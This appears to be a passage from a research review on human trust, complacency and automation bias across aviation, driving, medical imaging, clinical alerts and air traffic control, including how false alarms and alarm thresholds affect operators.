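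*The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks* (Ranes, Vogl and Atchley, 2025), a November report from the US Army Aeromedical Research Laboratory, describes a test of this link with 17 Army aviators. In each of four trials, they did four computer tasks at once for about five minutes: tracking a target, managing resources, monitoring a system and handling communications. They could switch on automation for any task, either on their own initiative or when a drop in their performance triggered a prompt. The automation was 70% reliable in two trials and 90% reliable in the other two.

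The aviators completed a questionnaire on their general readiness to trust automation before the trials, and rated their trust in this system on the Jian checklist after each one. Those with a higher general readiness also reported more trust in this system. Neither score predicted how long they used the automation (all p-values were above 0.48), and neither did the automation's reliability. Greater use was associated with better performance, at about one extra point of task score for every 10% more time, but it did not make the work feel easier.

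The aviators' tasks mattered more. Aviators turned automation on without prompting mostly for tracking and resource management, which need continual attention, and they accepted more of the system's prompts when their workload was high. Use that aviators initiated predicted sustained reliance better than use that the system prompted (coefficients of 0.309 and 0.193).

Ranes and colleagues interpret that last result as a sign that operators' sense of control matters. It may well, but the study did not assign people to start the automation themselves or wait for a prompt. Aviators presumably switched it on when they already meant to leave it on, and a prompt came only after problems had begun. The difference between the coefficients is also uncertain, falling just short of conventional statistical significance if the two estimates are treated as independent.

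Seventeen aviators are too few to rule out a link between trust and use. In a sample of that size, a simple correlation has to reach about 0.48 to be statistically significant. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.425 between how much people said they relied on an AI system and how often they followed its advice. The aviators' repeated trials make the comparison rough, but a link of that strength could easily have gone undetected. It would still have explained only 18% of the variation in behaviour. I think questionnaires probably carry some information about reliance, but far too little to replace a record of what operators did.

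### Whether risk makes people rely less

*Trust and Calibration in AI-Mediated Decision Support Under Conditions of Risk* (Fike, Wang and Bashir, 2026) reviews six studies, only one of which bears directly on whether people rely on a machine less when more is at stake. In that study, Fahnenstich and colleagues found that describing a decision as high-risk lowered people's trust in AI advice relative to human advice, but affected their stated trust more than their behaviour. Similarly, Klingbeil and colleagues found that when the AI made mistakes, people's trust ratings fell modestly and their reliance on it fell even less.

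Other results are mixed. Raees and Papangelis cite work in which people over-relied less when the right answer was worth more to them, for example when they wanted to avoid sending their boss an unprofessional email. Sato and colleagues (2020), whom Ranes and colleagues cite, found that trust in automation rose in risky scenarios with a heavy workload.

"Relying less" can mean checking the machine's advice more or doing the job by hand. The cost rule gives operators good reason to check more as C grows, but no reason to do the job by hand unless they are better at it than the machine, since a manual error would do as much harm. A study that records only whether people accepted the advice will miss any careful checking that came before acceptance. In several of the studies Fike and colleagues reviewed, the risk existed only in the task description, so participants had little reason to check.

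### Is calibration the right goal?

Benk and Sokol (2026), in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, argue that researchers have applied trust calibration well beyond the problems it was designed for. It suits problems with known options and a correct answer, but they think it fits badly where people are still working out what they want or where nobody can say what the right answer would have been.

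In one example, a hiker reaches a fork in foggy weather with a storm coming. An AI tool recommends the left path because it is shorter. But that path has no trees for shelter, and the hiker gets caught in the rain, slips and is hurt. The hiker was right to trust the tool's measurements, but distance was the wrong thing to ask about. Waiting for the fog to clear might have been better than taking either path. AI advice can also change what users want, and therefore the standard by which they would judge the advice.

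Benk and Sokol take Guo and colleagues' framework as the leading attempt to give the field better definitions, but they argue that it works only because somebody has already settled the options and put a value on each outcome. The cost rule has the same limitation, since it is useless to anyone who cannot estimate C even roughly.

I think the criticism is right about the cases it targets but doesn't apply to much high-criticality work. Benk and Sokol themselves accept calibration for well-defined problems, and finding a ship's true position is one. The criticism is stronger in a hospital, where a program may estimate a patient's chance of surviving an operation well, but the patient may care more about being able to live at home afterwards.

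## Over-reliance, complacency and automation bias

An operator can judge a machine correctly, check it about as often as necessary, and still be poorly prepared when it fails. After months of good service, the operator has little reason to look at the machine and other work to do, so the checks become less frequent. Usually nothing happens to correct the habit. When the machine does fail, hours may pass before anyone looks. Whoever finds the fault must then diagnose it and take over a job they may not have done by hand for a long time.

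The evidence for the earlier steps in this sequence is much better than the evidence for the last one.

### Constant and varying reliability

*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) reports the first experiments to measure the effect. Forty people took part in four half-hour sessions using a flight simulation on a desktop computer. In the main experiment, they tracked a target by hand and managed fuel while an automatic routine watched the engine gauges for malfunctions. The routine missed some malfunctions, which the participants had to catch themselves.

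For one group, the routine's detection rate stayed constant at either 87.5% or about 56%. For the other, it switched between the two levels every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes, the groups performed very differently. People with the constant routine caught about 33% of the malfunctions it missed, while those with the changing one caught about 82%.

High reliability alone can't explain this, because the constant group included people whose routine had been unreliable from the start. Consistent reliability seems to have mattered too, since participants whose routine kept changing had a continuing reason to look at the gauges.

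Complacency also depended on a heavy workload. Parasuraman and colleagues found that people who had only the gauges to watch caught the failures very efficiently, however reliable the routine was. Complacency in this experiment therefore depended on where people looked when several tasks competed for their attention. Telling operators to be more careful is unlikely to cure it, because any extra attention to the gauges has to come from the tracking or fuel tasks.

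Even the better routine missed one malfunction in eight, far more than anyone would tolerate in a working cockpit. The experiment can show that steady automation reduces detection, but its percentages are of little use for predicting how often people would miss failures in equipment that fails once in several years.

### Errors of omission and commission

The psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka studied automation that advises people and automation that watches gauges for them. They called the resulting errors automation bias and separated two kinds. An error of omission is missing an event because the automation did not report it. An error of commission is following incorrect automated advice even though other information contradicts it.

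Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does automation bias decision-making?*, compared students who had an automated aid with students who had only gauges. The aid was usually right, and the gauges, which both groups could see, were always right. When the aid failed to report an event, students who had it missed the event about 41% of the time, while students without it missed the same events only 3% of the time. When the aid recommended something the gauges contradicted, students followed it about 65% of the time. The first result is stronger evidence because the unaided group shows how many events students would have missed anyway.

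Experienced pilots made both kinds of error too. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues had airline pilots fly simulated routes on which the automation sometimes failed. In the trials that Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes, pilots flew from Los Angeles to San Francisco with displays much like those of a Boeing 747-400. During preparation, the experimenters reminded them that an engine fire would show on five indicators besides the central alert display. The display then showed a false engine-fire message. Virtually all the pilots shut down the engine, although they said in a questionnaire afterwards that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire.

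The pilots knew the right procedure and did not follow it. Some also remembered seeing other signs of fire that the simulator had never shown. These false memories suggest that a confident message can change what people think they saw, as well as make them look less. A pilot's later report that he checked is therefore weak evidence that he did.

Mosier and colleagues also tried making some pilots more accountable for their performance, but this had no significant effect. Pilots who already felt personally accountable checked more and made fewer errors. That is only a correlation, and an airline could not easily turn it into a policy, because the attempt to create the feeling failed.

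Writers now often use "automation bias" more loosely. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, a report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, applies the term to any tendency to rely too much on AI. The narrower definition is more useful for finding causes. A doctor who overlooks a tumour the software did not mark has made a different error from one who accepts a false mark, and the two may need different help.

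### Attention or a mental short cut?

Mosier and Skitka explained both errors as a short cut in which people use the automation's output instead of searching for and weighing the evidence. Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey later argued, in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), that complacency and automation bias overlap and that attention is central to both.

They describe a loop. After a period without failures, the operator is less ready to check the automation, and a heavy workload draws attention elsewhere. This continues as long as the automation remains correct. If the operator notices a failure, trust falls and checking increases for a while. An unnoticed failure does not have this effect, and the operator may even count it as another success.

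The loop fits the 1993 results well, since a routine that kept getting worse would repeatedly interrupt the drift. It also explains many errors of commission, in which people follow advice without opening the display that would contradict it. Others look at the right display and follow the advice anyway. Parasuraman and Manzey treat these cases as a lapse of attention too, in which people look at the information without processing it. That explanation is plausible, but such a lapse is very hard to distinguish from noticing the conflict and choosing to follow the advice.

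In the studies reviewed, both experts and novices became complacent, and simple practice did not eliminate the problem. Neither training nor instructions prevented automation bias, which also appeared in teams. For example, a second pilot who sees the same false message may agree with the first pilot.

### When sparse checking is rational

Neville Moray, who had worked on the milk plant experiments, and Toshiyuki Inagaki objected in 2000 to researchers inferring complacency from missed failures. Even an operator who divides attention perfectly among several things will sometimes be looking elsewhere when a failure appears. They argued that experimenters must first work out how often an operator should have checked, and call the operator complacent only if he or she checked less often than that.

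Suppose a fault appears on a gauge for ten seconds. An operator who glances at the gauge every 30 seconds will catch a third of such faults, and one who glances every 12 seconds will catch five in six. Those rates happen to be close to the two groups' results in 1993. We cannot tell from these rates alone which operator divided attention better, because that depends on what each would have lost by looking away from the other tasks.

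The cost rule for checking deals with a single output. A simple extension gives the best interval between checks on a machine that runs continuously. Let λ be the number of failures per hour, k the cost of each hour that a failure continues unnoticed, and c the cost of a check. If the operator checks every T hours and each check is certain to reveal a failure, a failure lasts T/2 hours on average before discovery. The cost per hour is c/T + λkT/2, which is lowest when:

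$$T = \sqrt{\frac{2c}{\lambda k}}$$

If a check costs 1 unit and an unnoticed failure costs 1,000 units an hour, the operator of a machine that fails once in 100 hours should check it about every 27 minutes. If the machine fails once in 10,000 hours, the best interval is about four and a half hours. With the more reliable machine, the average delay before the operator discovers a failure rises from 13 minutes to more than two hours, although the operator has done nothing wrong and the total hourly cost has fallen by nine-tenths.

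This supports Moray and Inagaki. Even sensible monitoring will sometimes detect a failure late, and investigators who see only the failure will easily mistake the delay for neglect. But this defence holds only if the operator knows the failure rate, which is hard to estimate from years of service with few failures, and if the rate stays the same when conditions change. It also does not excuse skipping an easy check when the possible loss is enormous, as happened on the Royal Majesty.

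*A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* attempts the comparison that Moray and Inagaki asked for. It assigns a penalty to each way of dividing attention in a flight simulation with one automated task, and applies this measure to results from earlier experiments. People with constant, highly reliable automation monitored less efficiently than they could have, which suggests that at least some complacency is real. In this model, the best strategy is the same however reliable the automation is, but under the square-root rule it depends on reliability. Whether an analyst judges people complacent can therefore depend on how the analyst weighs a missed failure.

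### More automation, better days and worse ones

If automation moves people's attention away from a task, automating more of the task should help them while the automation works and hurt them when it stops working. Researchers call this the lumberjack effect, after the saying that taller trees fall harder.

Linda Onnasch and colleagues tested it in 2014 by combining 18 experiments. Their critics Jamieson and Skraaning called the selection criteria reasonable. Each experiment compared at least two degrees of automation, where a higher degree meant that the machine took over more stages of the work or had more authority within a stage. Within each study, Onnasch and colleagues ranked the degrees of automation and the results, then calculated the correlation between the two rankings. A correlation of +1 means the result always rose with more automation, and −1 means it always fell.

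| Measure | Studies | Average correlation with more automation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance by hand after it broke down | 9 | −0.34 |
| Workload that people reported | 12 | −0.24 |
| Awareness of what was going on | 11 | −0.29 |

The gain in routine work is the best supported of these results. Five of the nine studies of breakdowns found that more automation made people worse at taking over, three found practically no relation, and one found the reverse. The method counted only whether a difference was statistically significant, so it shows the direction of the effects but not their size. In all but a few of the 18 studies, the participants were students or novices at the task.

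Designers often cite a further finding from this work, that the trade-off looked much sharper in six studies comparing automation that only analyses information with automation that also chooses what to do. In those studies, more automation correlated with better routine performance (+0.68) and worse performance after a breakdown (−0.90). This suggests keeping people involved in choosing actions wherever they may have to take over.

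The figure of −0.90 is weaker than it looks because only two of the six studies measured what people did after a breakdown, and the same three researchers, Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, ran both. The idea makes sense, since someone who chooses each action has to keep up with the situation, but it needs much more evidence as a general law about where automation becomes dangerous.

Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, looked for the same pattern among expert operators doing realistic tasks in a full nuclear plant simulator and did not find it. They suspect that simple and complex systems differ in kind, so results from students doing desktop tasks cannot predict behaviour in a control room where many processes interact.

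In one reply, *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues accept that more automation made no difference in the simulator but deny that the study tested their claim properly. The trade-off is well supported in the laboratory but still unsettled in complex plants. Caution is the better choice because planning for the trade-off means spending money to keep operators involved, while a designer who wrongly ignores it may discover the mistake during an emergency.

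### Hands-free driving

Partial driving automation creates the same conditions on public roads. The car steers, accelerates and brakes, while the driver has to watch the road and be ready to take over at any moment. The NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) examines two night-time crashes in early 2024 that killed three people. In each, a Ford Mustang Mach-E using BlueCruise, Ford's hands-free system, hit a stationary car at more than 70 mph. The recorders showed no braking or steering by either the driver or the car before impact.

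In the San Antonio crash, the driver was distracted, probably by the navigation display. Another car had just swerved around the stopped vehicle, so an attentive driver could have avoided it too. The NTSB attributed the distraction to over-reliance on the automation.

Ford's driver-monitoring camera counted a driver as distracted after five continuous seconds of looking away from the road. At its speed, this car would travel about 167 metres in that time. A brief glance at the road restarted the count. If half a second was enough to restart it, a driver could have looked away for four and a half seconds at a time, or nine-tenths of the trip, without receiving an alert.

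The driver also had little chance to learn about this limitation. Ford had designed the cruise control not to slow down, at speeds above 65 mph, for vehicles that its sensors had never detected moving, because signs and bridges could otherwise have caused needless braking. The owner's manual did not specifically mention this. A separate emergency braking system could detect stationary vehicles, but Ford told investigators that it would not expect the system to act in such conditions. Months of slowing smoothly behind moving traffic would have given a driver no evidence about how the car responded to stopped vehicles, so more of the same experience would have raised trust without improving calibration.

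The Philadelphia crash is less clear evidence of over-reliance. Alcohol had impaired the Ford's driver, and cannabis may have made the impairment worse. She was probably using a phone, and was travelling at 72 mph through a work zone with a 45 mph limit. The camera could not distinguish a driver watching the road from one looking at a phone held in the same line of sight. The NTSB blamed over-reliance and misuse, but added that Ford had allowed the system to operate well above the speed limit. It asked Ford to detect distraction that builds up over many short glances and to keep emergency braking on whenever BlueCruise is in use.

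The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration reviewed a larger set of 956 crashes in an investigation of Tesla's Autopilot that it closed in April 2024. It set aside about half, for reasons such as too little data or another vehicle being at fault. Of the remaining 467, it classed 211 as frontal collisions with a vehicle or obstacle that an attentive driver would have had time to avoid or hit less hard. Tesla had recalled about two million cars a few months earlier to strengthen its driver alerts, and the agency opened a new inquiry into whether that remedy was adequate.

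Crash files cannot show how common over-reliance is, because nobody investigates trips where a driver looked away and nothing happened. They also leave out crashes that the automation prevented. Studies of ordinary driving have not answered this question either. *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025) reports that some earlier studies found many more glances away from the road with automation on, while others did not. Crash investigations are most useful for showing how a particular design allowed drivers to stay inattentive.

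### Wrong advice in the clinic

Doctors who read scans with software are at risk of both kinds of automation bias, and experimenters can measure both by using scans whose correct readings they know. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Thomas Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 breast X-rays on the standard scale of suspicion for cancer. Each image came with a rating that the radiologists believed an AI system had produced. The first ten ratings were correct, to build trust, but the researchers made 12 of the next 40 wrong.

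| Radiologists | Right when the suggestion was right | Right when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped a good deal, but the most experienced readers, of whom there were only five, still gave the wrong rating in more than half the cases with bad suggestions. The suggestions were wrong far more often than a hospital would accept, and the radiologists were rating images in an experiment, not caring for patients. The results show that wrong suggestions can strongly influence trained readers, but they do not measure how many cancers such software causes doctors to miss.

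The overall results of real screening matter more for that. Veronica Hernström and colleagues (2025) reported on the MASAI trial, which assigned nearly 106,000 Swedish women to breast screening with or without AI support. Radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without it, though some may still have followed bad suggestions. The lumberjack effect would predict this pattern when the automation works.

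Ihsan Qazi and colleagues (2025) ran a randomised trial of language-model advice with 44 physicians in Pakistan, all trained in the use of AI. The physicians diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from OpenAI's GPT-4o. For half of the physicians, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations. Physicians with sound recommendations averaged 84.9%, and those with the flawed set averaged 73.3%, a difference of 14 percentage points after adjustment.

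The researchers planted the errors deliberately, so their result concerns how doctors respond to a mistake, and a better model would mainly change how often they encounter one. Newer models may make such mistakes less often, but if the constant-reliability experiments are any guide, doctors who encounter fewer errors may become worse at noticing them. The trial did not test this, and it used written cases, which give a doctor fewer independent signs than a patient does.

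### Losing the skill to take over

An operator who notices a failure in time still needs the skill to do the job, and without practice some parts of that skill fade faster than others. Inside Science's *How Cockpit Computers Prejudice Pilots' Performance* (2014) reports on a study in which Stephen Casner and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a 747 simulator. Their hands-on flying was a little rusty but mostly intact. They had more trouble with mental work, such as keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display and recognising a failed instrument. Pilots whose thoughts tended to wander while the automation flew had the most trouble.

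An airline that occasionally makes its pilots fly by hand may therefore preserve a skill they were already retaining, while their navigation and diagnosis skills continue to decline.

The most widely discussed medical evidence comes from four Polish centres that introduced AI for colonoscopy around the end of 2021. The software marks possible polyps on the screen during the examination. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues, 2025) looked only at colonoscopies done without the software, in the three months before and the three months after it was introduced. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

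Budzyń and colleagues studied colonoscopies that doctors performed without AI assistance, before and after their clinics introduced AI software for detecting polyps. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%) before the introduction and 145 of 648 (22.4%) afterwards, a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The researchers suggested that doctors who get used to the software become less motivated, less focused and less responsible when they work without it.

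Critics pointed out that the study compared two periods and did not randomly assign doctors to use AI. Venet Osmani, a researcher in clinical AI, noted that the total number of colonoscopies rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second, so tiredness or haste might explain the fall. Others doubted that such experienced doctors could lose skill within three months.

The critics can also point to the later period's examinations with the software, which found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, again below the earlier unaided rate. If the software helped at all, something besides lost skill had probably changed, such as the workload or the mix of patients. The study gives a good reason to monitor doctors' unaided performance after introducing AI, but it does not establish that AI caused the decline. Even a real decline might reflect inattention that would pass after a few weeks without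 the software. A trial that withdrew the software and followed the same doctors over a year could distinguish lost skill from temporary inattention.

### Automation bias in European law

The European Union's AI Act names automation bias in Article 14, which covers human oversight of high-risk AI systems. Providers must design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, override their output and stop them. Those people must also be able to remain aware of "the possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying on the output".

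None of this is binding yet. The high-risk rules were due to start applying in August 2026, but an amending law that came into force on 27 July 2026 postponed them, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026). They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in the Act itself, such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products already covered by EU safety law.

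On the evidence, awareness alone will not achieve much. The pilots who shut down a healthy engine had just heard about the other fire indicators, and the physicians in Qazi's study had taken a course on AI. Letting people experience automation failures during training has worked better. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey found in 2008 that it made operators of a simulated plant check more, though it did not eliminate the problem.

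Article 14 sets stricter rules for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features. With some exceptions for law enforcement and border control, nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have verified it separately. Separate verification is important because members of a team share automation bias. Two officers who look at the same match on the same screen, with the software's confidence score beside it, could satisfy a careless reading of the rule and still make the same mistake.

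## False alarms, missed warnings and under-reliance

The airline pilots who shut down a healthy engine believed a false alarm. Operators who hear false alarms every day are more likely to make the opposite mistake of responding late to a true alarm or switching the system off. False alarms are common even in well-designed systems because the dangers are rare and missing one has serious consequences.

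### The designer's threshold

Signal detection theory sorts a warning system's results into four kinds: hits (alarms during real danger), misses (dangers that set off no alarm), false alarms (alarms when nothing is wrong) and correct rejections (silence when nothing is wrong). Most systems measure something, such as distance or heart rhythm, that can look much the same in safe and dangerous cases, so the designer has to choose a threshold for the alarm. Lowering it produces more hits but also more false alarms. Only better sensors or better analysis can reduce misses and false alarms at the same time.

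Suppose a dangerous event occurs in 1 of every 1,000 cases, and an alarm system detects 99% of these events but also sounds in 1% of safe cases. The first column below shows the results for 100,000 cases. The second shows the results for the same system with a stricter threshold, assuming the system's measurements follow bell curves of equal width in safe and dangerous cases.

| | Sensitive threshold | Strict threshold |
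|---|---|---|
| Events detected | 99 of 100 | 94 of 100 |
| False alarms | 999 | 100 |
| Share of alarms that are true | 9% | 48% |

With the sensitive threshold, ten out of eleven alarms are false, even though the system is correct 99% of the time. Detecting every event would hardly help, since it would add only one more true alarm and leave the 999 false ones.

The strict threshold avoids 899 false alarms but misses five more events. It is the better choice only if a miss is less than about 180 times as harmful as a false alarm. When a miss means a collision and a false alarm means a wasted glance, the ratio may be in the thousands. In general, if a miss does harm M and a false alarm does harm F, the alarm should sound whenever the chance of danger is above F/(F+M). If M is 1,000 times F, that threshold is about one in a thousand.

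This calculation treats F, the harm from a false alarm, as fixed. If false alarms also make people slower to act on the next true alarm, F is higher than the calculation assumes and the threshold should be stricter. Designers therefore need to know how false alarms change behaviour.

### Two kinds of dependence

Joachim Meyer distinguished two ways of depending on an alarm, compliance and reliance. *Measures of reliance and compliance in aided visual scanning*, by Meyer, Wiczorek and Günzler, defines compliance as the tendency to take the action the alarm calls for, and reliance as the tendency to refrain from acting while the alarm is silent. An ideal operator's compliance would depend only on how often alarms are true, and reliance only on how often silence is safe. With the sensitive threshold above, 9% of alarms are true and silence is safe 99.999% of the time, so the operator should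 doubt each alarm but not check the gauges until one sounds.

Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, tested whether people behave this way. They had 32 students keep a drifting target centred with a joystick while watching a hard-to-read gauge for failures. One group had no aid, another had a perfect aid, and two had aids that were right in 60% of trials. The first of these imperfect aids caught all 40 failures but also sounded in 32 of the 40 trials without a failure. The second never gave a false alarm but missed 32 of the 40 failures. The researchers told the students which kind of error to expect.

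| | No aid | Perfect aid | Aid with false alarms | Aid with misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ability to tell failures from normal readings (d′, higher is better) | 3.03 | 3.20 | 2.04 | 2.61 |
| Seconds to respond, all failures | 0.82 | 0.42 | 1.91 | 0.88 |
| Seconds to respond when the aid correctly sounded | – | 0.41 | 1.69 | 0.37 |

Students whose aid missed failures relied less on its silence, so they watched the gauge themselves and their tracking got worse. They still responded to alarms as fast as students with the perfect aid.

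False alarms damaged both behaviours. Students whose aid gave false alarms took four times as long to respond to true alarms as those with the perfect aid. They also tracked the target worse before any alarm had sounded, even though their aid never missed a failure. Dixon and colleagues suggest that false alarms are so noticeable that people see the whole system as error-prone.

They also consider that the students may have looked at the gauge early to be ready for the alarm, but they doubt it because the same students were slow to decide once the alarm came. But the alarm sounded in 72 of 80 trials and was false in 32 of those, so a student waiting for it knew that it would probably sound and need checking. Looking early was sensible preparation, and it would have hurt tracking in the same way. People whose alarm sounds only once a week would not have that reason to look early.

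In *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights*, Wickens, Dixon and colleagues recorded pilots' eye movements and found that frequent false alarms drew attention to the gauges and away from other work. By contrast, in a study of cockpit traffic displays, *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, Wickens and Colcombe (2007) found that student pilots complied less as false alerts became more common, but flew better. They concluded that missed alerts were the more harmful error. Which error does more harm probably depends on how hard the underlying information is to check and what else the operator has to do.

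### The point where an aid does harm

In the 60% experiment, students with no aid detected failures better than students whose aid gave false alarms. In 2007, Christopher Wickens and Stephen Dixon tried to find the reliability below which people generally do better without an aid. They collected 35 comparisons from 16 studies, scored each by whether the aid had significantly helped or hurt, and fitted a line. The line crossed from harm to benefit at 70% reliability, with a 95% confidence interval of 63% to 77%.

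The 70% figure, which designers often quote, is weaker than that interval suggests. Rein, Masalonis and colleagues (2012), in *Separation Management*, repeated the analysis for the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), using the size of each effect in 34 comparisons from 12 studies. Their line crossed from harm to benefit at 65% reliability, with an interval of 39% to 72%. Reliability explained only 24% of the variation in how much the aids helped. All the negative effects came from two studies by one research group, including the student experiment described above, and without those two studies there would have been no crossing point to estimate.

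A single reliability percentage also doesn't show which type of error an aid makes. The two faulty aids in the student experiment were equally reliable, but the one that gave false alarms did far more damage. For rare events, reliability can be almost meaningless. If an event occurs in one case in 1,000, a broken alarm that never sounds is right 99.9% of the time.

Rein and colleagues met this problem when they assessed a tool that predicts conflicts between aircraft. The tool comfortably passed the 65% mark when they credited it with every pair of aircraft it had correctly left alone, but fell below even the lower limit of 39% when they gave it no credit for those pairs. The share of alerts that are true avoids this problem, but in the 12 studies it did not reliably predict how much an aid helped. Designers can use the 70% figure as a reason to test a weak aid against no aid, but not as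 a pass mark.

### Crying wolf in the cockpit

The cockpit system that prevents mid-air collisions, known as TCAS, gave many unnecessary warnings when US airlines began installing it in 1990. Controllers often level off a climbing aircraft 1,000 feet below another one. TCAS did not receive the controller's instruction, so it projected that the climb would continue and directed the crew above to move out of the way. Respondents to an FAA survey of 2,400 pilots and 1,700 controllers reported 359 unnecessary advisories to pilots following normal procedures (Flight Safety Foundation, 1992). Such frequent false alarms would also have seemed rude from a junior officer. Some controllers wanted the system disabled or limited to pointing out traffic.

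At Dallas-Fort Worth, crews in level flight still followed 37 of 43 TCAS instructions to climb or descend. *Pilot Non-Conformance to Alerting System Commands* (Pritchett and Hansman, 1997) cites a survey in which pilots said they had deliberately not followed TCAS in 24.7% of cases. Some of them could see the other aircraft or had learned over the radio what its crew intended to do. Disregarding TCAS for these reasons differs from the cry-wolf effect, in which past false alarms make people ignore a true one or respond to it late.

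All aircraft with the system had new software by the end of 1994, and the FAA's programme manager told FlightGlobal that it had cut unnecessary alerts by 50% to 70%. The NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (1993) describes a similar history for an earlier system that warns pilots of approaching ground. Nuisance alarms reduced pilots' confidence in that system until improved logic nearly eliminated the alarms, after which the system proved very effective.

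False alarms do not explain all the disobedience. In March 1992 a controller at Detroit told a Boeing 757 to climb, and TCAS then instructed the captain to descend. He kept climbing because he wrongly thought the controller's instruction took precedence. The other aircraft was also climbing, following its own TCAS instruction, and the two passed within 0.3 miles of each other, closer than they would have if neither had carried TCAS.

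Compliance also remained poor long after the early software was gone. Eurocontrol, which coordinates European air traffic, examined radar data on 1,184 TCAS instructions that lasted at least eight seconds, as FlightGlobal reported. After eight seconds, pilots were following 38% of the instructions correctly, not following 24%, and moving the opposite way in 33%. These figures are not comparable with the pilots' own reports from the 1990s, and the analysis did not establish why pilots went wrong. But confusion seems a likelier cause than distrust for many of the opposite responses, because a pilot who distrusts an alarm has little reason to do the reverse of what it instructs.

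### Hospital wards and air traffic control

Hospitals have the most persistent false-alarm problem. In *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices*, Barbara Drew and colleagues (2014) counted more than 2.5 million alarms from 461 intensive-care patients in 31 days. Of the 12,671 abnormal-heart-rhythm alarms they checked, 88.8% were false. Christopher Bonafide and colleagues (2015) filmed nurses at a children's hospital and found that nurses responded more slowly when they had received more non-actionable alarms in the previous two hours. The cry-wolf effect predicts this, but a nurse who has had many alarms may also be busier.

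Karen Nanji and colleagues (2014), in *Overrides of medication-related clinical decision support alerts in outpatients*, found that doctors also overrode 52.6% of the alerts from prescribing software. Reviewers judged 53% of a sample of these overrides appropriate. If the sample was typical, doctors wrongly dismissed about a quarter of all alerts. Readers cannot tell from the override rate alone whether doctors neglected a danger or already knew that the patient tolerated the drug.

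Air traffic controllers also work with frequent false alerts, and the best field study found no cry-wolf effect among them. Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009), in *False alerts in air traffic control conflict alerting system*, analysed radar tracks from before and after 495 alerts that two aircraft were getting too close. Of these alerts, 45% were false, and the share varied from 28% to 58%. More alerts went unanswered at centres with more false alerts, but the study found no evidence that controllers ignored true alerts or responded to them late. Controllers had often changed an aircraft's path before the alert sounded. A conference version, *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control*, adds that centres with more false alerts did not have more cases of aircraft getting too close.

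Controllers probably escape the effect because they are already watching the traffic on radar and use the alert to check their own judgment, whereas a nurse in the corridor may have only the sound of the alarm. The study's data fit this explanation, since controllers relied more on the absence of an alert, and complied less with the alerts they received, when a conflict was hard to picture.

The result may not hold where nearly every alert is false. Experts reviewed 315 conflict alerts recorded over 11 months in West African airspace and judged 313 false, according to *The impacts of systematic false alarms on air traffic controllers' situation awareness* (2024). A controller there would see a true alert about twice a year. The American controllers had far more reason to keep checking their alerts, because more than half were true.

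### When ignoring an alarm is sensible

The rule for checking a machine's output also applies to alarms, if the chance that the machine is wrong is replaced by the chance that the alarm is true. If 9% of alarms are true and a check reveals 80% of real dangers, checking is worthwhile whenever missing a danger would be more than 14 times as bad as spending the effort on a check. In high-criticality work it usually is, so operators should investigate these alarms even though most are false.

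Other information can change whether an alarm is worth checking. Suppose a pilot sees something that accompanies 95% of false alarms but only 5% of true ones. The chance that this alarm is true falls from 9% to about 0.5%, and missing a real event would have to be 240 times as bad as making a check to justify checking. Many controllers and doctors who dismiss an alert reason this way. An FAA study, *Human Factors Analysis of Safety Alerts in Air Traffic Control*, found that controllers did not respond to most of the alerts it examined, and many of those alerts were very brief.

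This defence is much weaker for a pilot who receives a TCAS instruction. According to the NTSB, pilots are allowed five seconds to recognise the alert, which leaves little time to check it. After the Eurocontrol findings, the international pilots' association warned that the aircraft a pilot can see may not be the one that set off the alarm. When both aircraft carry TCAS, the system gives them opposite instructions, so a pilot who disobeys also makes the other crew's avoidance manoeuvre less effective.

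### Graded alarms

An ordinary alarm gives the same signal for a near-certain danger and a remote possibility. A graded alarm, or likelihood alarm, uses different signals depending on how likely the danger is. The system with the sensitive threshold gives 99 true and 999 false alarms. If the designer can separate out 100 strong alarms, of which 80 are true, the remaining 998 include only 19 true ones, or 1.9%. The system detects as many events as before, but the operator can now respond at once to strong alarms and fit the weak ones around other work.

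Sorkin, Kantowitz and Kantowitz (1988), in *Likelihood Alarm Displays*, tested alarms that used colours or spoken phrases to indicate how likely a problem was. People tracked a target while monitoring a set of numbers. The alarms could help them divide their attention better, and did not necessarily add to the load. But Wickens and Colcombe found no benefit from three levels of alert over two in their cockpit experiments.

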